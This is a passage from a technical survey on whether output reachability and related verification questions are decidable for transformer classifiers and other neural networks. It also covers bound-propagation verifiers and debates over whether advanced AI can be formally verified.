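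These are worst cases, and they require classifiers that maintain very large counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for subclasses that cannot maintain such counters and may take less computation to verify. They say the evidence is mixed on whether models can learn such succinct solutions.

### Why the bounds differ

The EXPSPACE result does not conflict with the NEXPTIME bound for fixed precision, because its hardness proof is for unique-hard attention. Bergsträßer and colleagues refer to "fixed-precision transformers" in their abstract, and their proof does work when numbers have a fixed number of bits, but it does not carry over to fixed-precision softmax, which they leave for future work. The two kinds of attention differ in power. If the classifier takes its label from an end marker after the message, rightmost unique-hard attention can recognise messages that end with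 b, but the masked fixed-precision softmax transformers of Li and Cotterell cannot.

The classifiers in the NEXPTIME theorem of Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange also have no mask. The EXPSPACE proof requires looking up the most recent cell with a given column number, which these classifiers cannot do because their only information about order comes from the periodic encoding.

Tie-breaking makes a similar difference. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that output reachability is in NEXPTIME if every layer of a unique-hard classifier uses the same mask but breaks ties to the left. The formula for such a classifier, like the one for constant-precision softmax, needs only the operator "at some earlier position", so the classifier's shortest witness is also at most exponentially long.

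Finally, "exponential" means different things in these results because they measure the classifier's size differently. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the length of its shortest binary description, whereas Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange include the full value of the encoding's period. A period of one million adds one million to their measure, though it can be written in 20 binary digits.

The table lists the main cases. Witness lengths are worst cases for the shortest witness, relative to the size measure of the theorem concerned.

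| Class | Decidable? | Shortest witness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in the tiling, counting and C-RASP proofs | no | no computable bound | – |
| Tiling classifiers with a length limit n in unary | yes | at most n | NP-complete |
| Tiling classifiers with a length limit n in binary | yes | at most n, which can be exponential in the number of digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two causal attention layers with one head each, prompts of fixed length | yes | the fixed length | NP-complete to decide whether a witness exists, co-NP-complete to certify that none does |
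| Fixed precision, periodic encodings, no mask | yes | at most exponential | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed precision, arbitrary b-bit encodings, no mask | yes | at least exponential | NEXPTIME-hard |
| Softmax with constant precision inside and outside attention, causal mask, no encodings | yes | exponential | in NEXPTIME |
| Unique-hard attention to earlier positions, ties to the left, no encodings | yes | at most exponential | in NEXPTIME |
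| Unique-hard attention to earlier positions, ties to the right, no encodings | yes | doubly exponential | EXPSPACE-complete |

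## The same question for other networks and for real-valued inputs

Output reachability can be decidable even when a network has infinitely many possible inputs. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a feedforward network that reads three real numbers ever produces a given output. The difference is that a feedforward network always computes with the same number of units, while a transformer does more computation on a longer message.

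### Feedforward networks

Take a ReLU network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$y = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ x_2 - x_3).$$

Can the output reach 1.5? Each unit can reach 1 on its own, so looking at them separately shows only that y is at most 2. A case split gives the exact answer. A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on, and otherwise it returns 0. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is linear:

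| First unit | Second unit | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ > x₂ > x₃ | x₁ − x₃ |
| active | inactive | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ x₃ | x₁ − x₂ |
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ > x₃ | x₂ − x₃ |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ | 0 |

The output is at most 1 in every case, so no input reaches 1.5. Four small calculations settle the question for infinitely many inputs.

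In a larger network, each case is a system of linear inequalities, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The list of active units is therefore a certificate for the answer "yes", and the problem is in NP. Finding the right list is hard because even 300 units have about 10^90 possible lists.

The problem is also NP-hard, because a network can be used to restrict real inputs to 0 or 1. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − 2·max(0, x − ½) is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be 0 makes x a bit. Linear inequalities over bits can then express logical conditions, such as "x or y or not z", which holds exactly when x + y + (1 − z) ≥ 1. Deciding whether a list of such conditions has a solution is a standard NP-complete problem. Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, credit the NP-completeness result to Katz and colleagues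 and note that Sälzer and Lange later repaired parts of the proof, mainly those about representing real numbers.

Rounding can make verification harder. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) cite a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard for networks with rounded numbers if the condition to check can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP.

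A transformer applies its feedforward network at every position, so a message of n tokens involves n copies of each ReLU unit. There are still finitely many cases for a fixed n, but infinitely many if message length is unlimited.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a message one token at a time and uses the same weights at each step to update a vector called the hidden state. A longer message therefore gives the network more computation steps. Output reachability, which Bollig calls the emptiness problem for recurrent networks, is undecidable if the hidden state can hold arbitrarily large exact numbers.

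Schilling and Zimmermann prove a closely related result for a ReLU network in a control loop, where the network's output becomes its next input. Their network simulates a two-counter machine, a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold natural numbers. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter (unless it is already 0), or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. The halting problem for these machines is undecidable.

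Three numbers describe the machine at any moment: the current line p and the counters c and d. For each line number ℓ, the network computes a flag:

$$u = \max(0,\ p - \ell + 1), \qquad f = \max(0,\ u - 2\max(0,\ u - 1)).$$

The flag f is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number p. With it, the network can carry out each kind of instruction:

- To add 1 to c, it adds f to both c and p.
- To subtract 1 from c, it replaces c with max(0, c − f) and adds f to p.
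- To jump to line m if c is 0, it computes z = max(0, f − c), which is 1 only if the machine is at line ℓ and c is 0. It then adds f + (m − ℓ − 1)·z to p.

The network does this for all lines at once, but only the current line's flag is 1, so only that line has an effect. Suppose line 0 adds 1 to c, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if d is 0, and line 2 stops the machine. The values of (p, c, d) are

(0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0), …

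Since d is always 0, the machine never reaches line 2, and c grows forever. Three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights are enough to simulate any two-counter machine in this way.

A recurrent network can turn the simulation into a classifier by carrying out one step of the machine per token, whatever the token is, and accepting if the machine has halted by the end of the message. The network accepts some message exactly when the machine halts. Only the message's length matters, so a vocabulary of one token is enough. A machine that halts after 1,000 steps has a witness of 1,000 tokens. For the same run, the witness in the tiling proof is about 500 times as long because it has to contain the whole record of the run.

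After t steps, neither counter can be larger than t, so a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the message length is enough. With a fixed number of bits, the hidden state can take only finitely many values, so the network is a finite automaton and output reachability is decidable.

### State-space models and graph networks

State-space models also carry a hidden state from token to token, but each layer updates it by a linear rule. The rule "new state = old state + input" keeps an exact count of a token. If a ReLU network compares these counts and a second layer counts the positions where a comparison fails, the two layers can run any C-RASP program of depth 2. The model also needs a residual connection, so that the token at each position remains available. Output reachability is therefore undecidable for state-space models that can keep exact running totals. This argument follows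 from the definitions, but it doesn't apply to models that multiply the old state by a factor below 1 at every step, because their counts fade. With a fixed number of bits, a state-space model is a finite automaton, like a recurrent network.

Graph neural networks take a graph of nodes and edges as input. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is undecidable for some of these networks.

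### Real-valued inputs of fixed length

Most work on robustness is about whether small changes to one message's embedding vectors can change its label. The message's length stays the same, but the vectors can vary over a continuous region.

For average-hard attention and ReLU, this question is decidable. At a fixed length, there are finitely many choices of active units and of positions with the highest score. Each choice gives a system of inequalities, which are polynomial rather than linear because attention multiplies queries by keys. Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, the logical connectives, and "for all" and "there is". The undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem does not apply here, because that problem asks for integer solutions and these unknowns can be any real numbers.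 For example, x² = 2y² has the real solution x = √2, y = 1, although its only integer solution is x = y = 0.

Softmax brings in the exponential function. In the toy spam filter's message "hello hello prize", let the first vector move gradually from *hello* to *prize*, so that it is (1 − t, t, 0, 0) for some t between 0 and 1. The last position's scores are then (2 − t, 2, 1), and the filter returns "spam" exactly when

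$$e^{1-t}\left(\tfrac12 - 2t\right) + \tfrac{e}{2} - \tfrac32 \le 0.$$

This happens from about t = 0.218 onwards. A computer can approximate this threshold to any accuracy, but Tarski's algorithm does not apply because t appears both inside and outside the exponent.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers stays decidable if statements may also contain the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that this problem is equivalent to verifying networks with four activation functions: ReLU, the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), tanh, and NLReLU, τ(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1). Verifying a network here means deciding whether some real input and the resulting output satisfy a given condition.

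Translating such a query into a statement with exponentials is easy. For example, y = σ(x) becomes (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ.

Translating statements into queries takes more work, because these networks cannot multiply two unknowns. Isac and colleagues use logarithms instead, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive numbers. For x between 0 and 1, the activation functions give the logarithm through the identity

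$$\ln x = \sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \tau(x).$$

At x = ½, the right side is 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, which is ln ½ to within rounding. The network cannot compute the inverse of σ, but a query can add an unknown input a and require that σ(a) = x. When x ≥ 1, ln x is τ(x − 1).

Tarski's problem includes statements that mix "for all" and "there is", but a query can only express that some input exists. The proof therefore relies on a result of Macintyre and Wilkie, who showed that solving Tarski's problem only requires deciding "there is" statements in which the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) replaces the ordinary exponential. Queries can express this function with logarithms and products.

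NLReLU is rare in practice, but the translation into queries requires it. For networks with only ReLU, σ and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable, but a negative answer would not show that it is undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

Tarski's problem is still open. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This unproved conjecture limits the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) studies a list of axioms that a version of the conjecture would make complete. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still describes decidability as a conjecture. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection of results that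 an OpenAI model had produced by early October, includes Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers but not Tarski's problem.

### What carries over to softmax attention

The translation from queries to statements also works for softmax. If the scores are s₁, …, s_n, the weight of position j satisfies

$$w_j \cdot (e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}) = e^{s_j}.$$

The rest of attention needs only addition and multiplication. Layer normalisation adds a square root, and a statement can express y = √x as y² = x and y ≥ 0. A positive answer to Tarski's problem would therefore mean that reachability is decidable for softmax classifiers with real-valued inputs of fixed length.

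Isac and colleagues do not cover attention, but a short argument shows that softmax can replace NLReLU in the other translation. If a head attends to two positions with scores s and 0, the position with score s gets the weight σ(s). Scores are products, so one head can compute σ(ab) from two input coordinates a and b, and another can compute σ(c). These weights are equal exactly when ab = c, because σ never takes the same value twice. A query can therefore require ab = c. It can also require z = eˣ by adding an unknown y and requiring y = σ(x) and z(1 − y) = y. With products and exponentials, a query can express the statements of Macintyre and Wilkie.

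So reachability for these softmax classifiers is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's problem is yes. The argument assumes that input coordinates can be any real numbers and that an output exactly at the threshold counts as reached. Robustness queries usually allow only inputs in a small region around a message, and for these queries only the translation into statements is certain to work.

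In a bounded region, the lack of an exact algorithm matters only when the highest possible output is exactly at the threshold. An algorithm can evaluate the classifier on finer and finer grids. If the highest output is above the threshold, the algorithm eventually finds an input whose output is above it. If the highest output is below the threshold, the algorithm can eventually prove that no input reaches it, using a limit on how fast the output can change between grid points. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that, with a small error tolerance, reachability is NP-complete for networks whose activation functions have bounded slope, such as ReLU and σ.

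These results do not extend to messages of unlimited length, because a single statement has a fixed number of unknowns.

### Models that generate text before answering

Each token a model generates gives it another pass through its layers, so a model that writes intermediate text can compute for as long as it keeps writing. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* uses this to simulate counter machines with softmax attention and a causal mask. The last token records the machine's state, and the counts of tokens written so far give the values of its counters.

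For example, C-RASP cannot determine whether a string of a's has even length, but it can with intermediate tokens. The model writes one token for each a, alternating between o (odd) and e (even):

- If #a > #o + #e, it writes e after an o, and o after any other token.
- If #a = #o + #e, it writes "yes" after an e and "no" after an o.

After aaaa, the model writes o, e, o, e and then "yes". The difference #a − #o − #e is a counter that goes down by 1 with each o or e. To simulate a general counter machine, the model writes one token per step of the machine. Each counter is a linear combination of token counts, and C-RASP can test whether it is 0.

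This makes even the outcome on one given input undecidable. For any counter machine, an algorithm can construct a model that, given the single token a, answers "yes" exactly when the machine halts. If generation has no limit, no algorithm can determine for every such model whether it ever answers "yes". If the number of generated tokens is limited, the question is decidable, because an algorithm can run the model up to the limit.

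The single-input result needs no positional encodings. To compute everything a Turing machine can on inputs where order matters, C-RASP with intermediate tokens needs relative positional encodings, which depend on the distance between two tokens. Without them, it cannot even recognise palindromes.

### Why finite precision changes the result

At finite precision, a transformer can produce only finitely many different output sequences, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* They consider a model that always picks the most likely next token, so prompts that it cannot distinguish lead to the same output. Suppose each prompt consists of m vectors with d coordinates, all vectors have size at most r, and the model cannot detect differences smaller than ε. The number of different outputs is then at most

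$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}.$$

With d = 2, r = 1, ε = ½ and three prompt vectors, this is 5⁶ = 15,625. A five-token vocabulary has 5⁷ = 78,125 sequences of length 7, so the model can produce at most a fifth of them. Each additional token in the sequence divides this maximum share by five.

For prompts of any length, Meyer and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the model cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same distribution. The number of outputs across all prompts is then finite, if an output that never ends counts as one.

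They tested the bound for fixed prompt lengths by optimising up to five prompt vectors to make models from the Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families reproduce a given text. The text length at which the models succeeded half the time grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, as predicted. The basic theoretical bound on this growth rate was about 8 to 20 times the measured rate.

This does not conflict with Turing-completeness, because the two results assume different levels of precision. The model that tests for even length writes n intermediate tokens for n a's, so it has infinitely many outputs. To stop at the right time, it must distinguish #a = #o + #e from the case where the two sides differ by 1. In a text of a million tokens, a difference of 1 changes the token shares by about a millionth. The Turing-completeness proof allows a model to detect ever smaller differences, while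 Meyer and colleagues fix the smallest difference it can detect.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* similarly concludes that no single finite-precision transformer is Turing-complete, even with intermediate tokens. It lists the softmax proof among those that need a new transformer for each maximum input length, but that proof uses the same weights at all lengths and only multiplies the attention scores by log n.

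Finite precision can also make the outcome on a given input decidable. If a model has a causal mask and no positional encodings, and its heads keep running totals with a fixed number of bits, then it has finitely many internal states. Its output must therefore either end or start to repeat, and an algorithm can detect which.

External memory removes this limit. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* also proves that finite-precision transformers can simulate any Turing machine when they run as agents, in a loop with simple tools and a memory. If the memory has no size limit, no algorithm can determine, for every such agent and task, whether the agent will ever finish.

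## What follows for verification, and what does not

For the undecidable classes, no verification method can be fully automatic, always correct, and guaranteed to finish with an answer on every classifier, but a method can have any two of these properties.

A verification method is sound if every model it approves has the property in question, and complete if it approves every model that has the property. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange conclude that no method is "fully automatic, sound and complete" for the class in their tiling proof. They add that their theorem does not rule out incomplete methods, and that the existing methods they found for verifying transformers are all incomplete.

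An automatic method that always stops and is never wrong must answer "don't know" for infinitely many classifiers. If it gave that answer for only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers for those classifiers would produce a method that decides the whole class, which is impossible.

### Finding a witness and excluding one

A witness proves that the label is reachable, because anyone can run the filter on it and check the output. It doesn't matter whether the witness came from a systematic search, a lucky guess or an unreliable attack program. But no procedure can prove every true claim that no witness exists.

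If an engineer runs a search for witnesses alongside the method, the search eventually settles every classifier that has one. Infinitely many classifiers must still get only a "don't know" answer, and none of them has a witness.

Proving most safety claims means showing that no witness exists. Claims about usefulness are often easier to prove. For example, one invoice is enough to prove that a filter lets some invoices through. An attacker also needs only one message, so the defender needs an argument that covers all of them.

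### Richer questions inherit the difficulty

Many practical questions contain output reachability as a special case. In one example from Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, a permitted value must immediately follow every key. Suppose a model checks forms, the only key is *date*, and the permitted values are *2025* and *2026*. The owner wants to verify that the model accepts no form that breaks the rule. The form "date 2026 date" breaks it because nothing follows the second *date*. If the model accepts this form, the owner has a counterexample. If a search finds no counterexample, the owner still has to prove that none exists, as in output reachability.

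An algorithm for this task would also decide output reachability. If every token in the vocabulary is declared a key, the last token of any message is a key with nothing after it. Every message then breaks the rule, so the model passes the check exactly when it accepts no messages.

Verifying a rule with one key and one permitted value is no easier. The classifiers in the counting proof check a system of equations between token counts. We can add two tokens, *key* and *value*, and two equations that require exactly one *key* and no *value*. Every message that such a classifier accepts then breaks the rule. The classifier therefore passes verification exactly when the original equations have no solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every system.

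In their other example, an analyst has a list of spam indicators and looks for the smallest set of them that always triggers rejection. Suppose the indicators are *free*, *prize* and *click*, and the filter accepts the messages "free click" and "prize click". The first message shows that *free* and *click* don't guarantee rejection, even together. The second shows the same for *prize* and *click*. If any set works, the smallest is therefore either *free* and *prize* or all three indicators.

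Two messages were enough to exclude all the other sets. To show that *free* and *prize* together always trigger rejection, the analyst has to account for every message that contains both words, whatever its length and other contents. An algorithm that found the smallest set for every filter would again decide output reachability, because the smallest set is empty exactly when the filter rejects everything.

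Engineers also want to check whether two models are equivalent, for example whether a compressed model always returns the same label as the original. If output reachability is undecidable for a class of classifiers, and the class contains one that rejects every input, then equivalence is undecidable for that class too. This is because a classifier is equivalent to the one that rejects every input exactly when it accepts nothing.

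For C-RASP the converse holds too, as *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* explains. Given two programs, an algorithm can write a third that accepts exactly the strings that only one of them accepts. The two programs are equivalent if and only if the third accepts nothing. For the conditions #a > #b and #a ≥ #b, the third program accepts the strings with equally many a's and b's, and a search finds "ab" at once. If the two programs were equivalent, the search would never end.

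### Deployed models have limited length and precision

A deployed model reads at most a fixed number of tokens and computes with a fixed number of bits. It has finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm can decide output reachability by trying them all. Undecidability in the strict sense therefore does not apply to such a model.

The difficulty that remains is cost. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are

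$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

messages of full length. At a million runs per second, checking all messages of three tokens would take about four years, and checking those of four tokens about 200,000 years.

Random testing covers more lengths, but it only bounds how common witnesses are and cannot show that none exist. If a million messages chosen at random include no witness, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in a million messages are witnesses. Among 10^4699 messages, this still allows more than 10^4693 witnesses. The bound also does not limit an attacker's chance of finding one, because an attacker does not choose messages at random.

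A cleverer algorithm need not try every message, and it may finish quickly for many models. But the worst-case results, from NP-completeness upwards, also apply to problems with a length limit or fixed precision, so an algorithm that is fast on every model is unlikely. These results don't show that any particular deployed model is a hard case. Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress on verifying feedforward networks, with an annual competition for verification tools, while transformers "remain largely out of reach".

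A proof that assumes a length limit also covers only messages within that limit. If a developer doubles the number of tokens a model can read, the old proof does not rule out a witness between the old limit and the new one. For example, the classifier for x² − 61y² = 1 (with at least one b) rejects every message of up to a billion tokens, but it has a witness of just under two billion tokens.

With fixed precision and periodic positional encodings, an algorithm can rule out witnesses of every length, but the computation required may be exponential or worse. So the finite-model objection shows that verification is possible in principle, but it can still require too much computation to be practical.

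### The proofs use weights that nobody trained

The weights in the undecidability proofs come from a Turing machine or an equation. Training adjusts weights to fit examples and might never produce similar weights.

The training experiment by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues is relevant to this objection. They trained softmax encoders to check whether a string with n a's has at most n^k b's. For k = 2, a string with three a's may have up to nine b's.

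The encoders had no positional encodings. For each degree, they were trained in a single pass on 500,000 strings of up to 500 letters, half to be accepted and half to be rejected. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues tried one to five layers with one, two or four heads each. They used separate validation data to choose the best models, then tested those on new strings.

The last two columns of the table follow from the definition of the task. They give the smallest number of a's that makes a string of that length acceptable.

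| Degree k | Accuracy, up to 500 letters | Accuracy, 501 to 1,000 letters | a's needed at length 501 | a's needed at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 251 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 22 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 4 | 4 |

Training can therefore produce transformers that approximate non-linear counting conditions well and remain fairly accurate on inputs up to twice the training length. This weakens the objection, because such conditions don't require hand-built weights.

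But the high degrees are less demanding than they look. For k = 5, a string of 501 to 1,000 letters is acceptable exactly when it has at least four a's. The same rule holds for all strings of 247 to 500 letters, so the encoder can learn it from the training data. It has to distinguish three a's from four in a long string, but it doesn't have to compute a fifth power. Degree 2 is a better test because the threshold rises from 22 to 32 over the same lengths. Accuracy on the longer strings was also lowest for degree 2.

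Another experiment is closer to the equations in the undecidability proof because it requires an exact product. The encoders had to accept strings of m a's, then n b's, then exactly mⁱnʲ c's, for five choices of i and j. Accuracy was again 0.99 on strings of up to 500 letters. On longer strings it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 and was lowest for i = j = 3.

For i = j = 3, however, the number of c's grows so fast that only 16 strings of up to 500 letters satisfy the condition, and only seven more have between 501 and 1,000 letters. Since half of the training strings satisfy the condition, those 16 must occur many thousands of times, and an encoder could do well on the shorter test strings by memorising the 16. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues call for more focused studies of how well transformers learn the polynomial conditions they can express.

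Neither experiment shows that training produces the classifiers used in the undecidability proof. Those classifiers must distinguish a polynomial value of 0 from 1 at every length without error, so an encoder that mislabels one string in twenty is a different classifier with different witnesses.

The model's errors don't make it easier to verify, though. The owner still needs to know what the model accepts, including at lengths where it no longer follows the intended rule. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* notes that even in controlled experiments, the performance of trained transformers "inevitably degrades at long enough lengths".

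Output reachability may still be decidable for all classifiers that training produces. Proving this would require a precise definition of that class and an algorithm that works for every classifier in it. The algorithm would help only if the verifier knew that a model belonged to the class. A model from an untrusted supplier might not belong, because somebody could have set its weights by hand.

### A particular model may still have a proof

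Proofs about particular classifiers are still possible despite undecidability. For example, the argument about even numbers shows that x² = 2y² has no witness with at least one a. But no automatic method can find a proof for every classifier that has no witness.

For the tiling classifiers, it is even possible to construct a case that a given method misses. Take any automatic method that never wrongly reports "no witness". Then write a program M that

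1. constructs the tiling classifier for M itself, which accepts exactly the complete records of M's run,
2. applies the method to this classifier,
3. halts if the method reports "no witness", and otherwise runs forever.

(A standard theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text in this way.)

If the method reported "no witness" for this classifier, M would halt, and the record of its run would be a witness, so the report would be wrong. Since the method never wrongly reports "no witness", it never gives that report for this classifier. M therefore runs forever, and the classifier has no witness.

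Anyone who knows that the method is sound can use this argument to work out the answer that the method misses. A programmer can add that answer to the method, but the extended method is a new program, and the same construction produces another classifier whose answer it misses. The theorem rules out a complete method, but it sets no fixed limit on how far people can improve the methods they have.

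### The claim that nobody can verify advanced AI

Some papers draw a broader conclusion from undecidability. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that guaranteeing the safety of a superintelligent system is mathematically impossible. They apply Rice's theorem to the property of being safe and assume that a superintelligent system might run any program.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected to this conclusion in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem concerns a procedure that must work for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easier to verify. The Centre compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. It also suggested that engineers could build AI systems that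 don't run arbitrary programs.

The results on encoder classifiers show that this last suggestion does not guarantee a general verification procedure. An encoder classifier always halts and cannot run arbitrary programs, but output reachability is still undecidable for several classes of them. The reply's main point stands, because these theorems also concern whole classes of classifiers. CSER grants that a program can be too complex to predict in practice even if it is predictable in principle.

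Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a more recent version of the broad claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper defines general AI as a system that can carry out any computation and keep rewriting its own code. It proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next rewrite. From this and related results, the paper concludes that no system can be both truly general and certifiably safe over time.

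That conclusion is stronger than the proofs support. They show that no algorithm can correctly classify every such system as safe or unsafe, but some of these systems can still be proved safe. For example, a program that runs any program it is given, but deletes a certain word from everything it prints, can carry out any computation and never prints that word. Even if it can rewrite all of its code except the deleting step, it will still never print the word. Gumbau Mezquita regards such safeguards as sacrificing generality, but this program gives up only the freedom to change that one step. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that an algorithm can verify a single fixed, finite system, though doing so may take a lot of computation.

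In the position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the hardness of verification, including the result on unique-hard attention, to argue that alignment, meaning making AI systems act in accordance with human values, is not solvable. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that particular systems or properties may be easy to verify. In this account, the results limit the prospect of a general procedure that certifies alignment in open-ended use. The theorems on encoder classifiers support a limit of this kind.

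Großmann also argues that alignment is not well defined. People disagree about which values an AI system should follow, and their values change. Verification cannot resolve this, because it requires an exact statement of what to prove. Even a simple, exact rule may fail to capture what its author wants. For example, a filter that provably blocks every message containing the word "prize" can still let "pr1ze" through.

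## Verification methods that remain possible

An engineer can still prove useful statements about a classifier by accepting some limitation. Some methods may return "unknown", some cover only a limited set of inputs, some work only for certain kinds of models, and some leave a chance of error. The claims an engineer can make depend on which limitation the method has.

### Bound propagation

Most transformer verifiers are incomplete. They start from one message, let its embedding vectors vary within a small region, and compute bounds on every later value, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lower bound on the output is above the threshold, no point in the region changes the label. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", because either the label changes somewhere in the region or the bounds are too loose to rule that out.

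Take the toy spam filter and the message "hello hello prize" again. Let the first vector move from *hello* towards *prize*, so that it is (1 − t, t, 0, 0) with t between 0 and 0.2. The label stays "not spam" throughout, since it changes only at about t = 0.218, but the verifier has to prove this. With attention weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the filter returns "not spam" when

$$u = w_1(1-2t) + w_2 - w_3 - \tfrac12$$

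is positive.

The simplest method computes a separate interval for each number. The last position's scores are (2 − t, 2, 1), so w₁ is at least 0.3744, w₂ is at least 0.4223 and w₃ is at most 0.1683. The factor 1 − 2t is at least 0.6. The lower limit on u is therefore 0.3744 · 0.6 + 0.4223 − 0.1683 − 0.5 ≈ −0.021. Because this is negative, the method returns "unknown". This worst case cannot occur, because w₁ is lowest at t = 0.2 and w₂ is lowest at t = 0.

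Linear functions of t keep track of this connection. A convex curve, such as the exponential, lies below the chord between its endpoints and above any of its tangents. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, explain how earlier verifiers enclosed softmax by drawing such lines for the exponentials and for the reciprocal of their sum. In this small example, we can draw the lines for the weights directly:

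$$w_1 \ge 0.422 - 0.244t, \qquad w_2 - w_3 \ge 0.266 + 0.11t.$$

The product of w₁ and b = 1 − 2t also needs a linear limit. Since w₁ is at least 0.374 and b is at least 0.6, the product (w₁ − 0.374)(b − 0.6) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

$$w_1 b \ge 0.6\,w_1 + 0.374\,b - 0.2244.$$

Together, these inequalities give u ≥ 0.1688 − 0.7844t, which is at least 0.0119 for t up to 0.2, so the verifier has proved that the label does not change. The verifier handles the dot products of queries and keys in the same way.

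The upper limits w₁ ≤ 0.423 and b ≤ 1 give another valid inequality, w₁b ≥ w₁ + 0.423b − 0.423. With this one, the lower limit on u falls to −0.008 at t = 0.2, so the answer is "unknown" again.

Shi and colleagues, who developed linear bounds for transformers in 2020, always used the inequality from the lower limits here. Bonaert and colleagues published a faster and more precise method in 2021. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the two inequalities for each product and adjust the mixture by gradient descent. They tested models with up to six layers, eight heads and a hidden size of 512, as well as the four-layer model TinyBERT, varying the embedding of a single word in each test.

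For the six-layer models, the new method certified regions up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did. It was also much slower. On the models trained on film reviews, it took 973.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.4 seconds for theirs.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) eliminates one source of looseness. Given an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient for each position, it computes the exact minimum of the softmax-weighted sum of the coefficients. At the minimum, each score is at one end of its interval. After sorting the K positions by coefficient, only K + 1 combinations need checking. In each, the positions with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest.

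In the toy filter, the coefficients are at worst (0.6, 1, −1), and only the first score varies, between 1.8 and 2. The minimum is at 1.8. The methods compare as follows for t up to 0.2:

| Method | Lower limit on u | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | −0.021 | unknown |
| Lines, product bounded from the upper limits | −0.008 | unknown |
| Lines, product bounded from the lower limits | 0.012 | "not spam" throughout |
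| Exact softmax minimum | 0.014 | "not spam" throughout |
| True minimum | 0.014 | – |

The exact softmax minimum equals the true minimum here only because all the worst cases occur at the same t. In larger models, the scores and coefficients may never reach their worst values at the same input.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested small image classifiers with one attention block. When the classifier had to tell handwritten zeros from ones and each pixel could change by up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images they could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. When it had to distinguish ten kinds of clothing and each pixel could change by up to 0.02, the share of all images they could certify rose only from 5.6% to 14.0%, although the classifier labeled 70.8% correctly.

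When the answer is "unknown", a verifier can split the region and try again on each part. For the toy filter, even separate intervals are enough after splitting the range of t at 0.1 and 0.15, which gives lower limits on u of 0.079, 0.045 and 0.005. But splitting can be slow. On the small attention blocks that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi selected, a verifier of this kind took 268 to 395 seconds per case, while their method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds.

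The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting and supports transformers. It came first among 13 tools in the field's annual competition in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer added 10 points to a tool's score, "unknown" added none, and a wrong answer subtracted 150.

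After a successful run, a user can claim that no change to this word's vector within the stated distance changes the label of this message. The claim doesn't cover other messages. It may not cover many replacement words either because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a small region around a word's vector may contain the vectors of few meaningful words.

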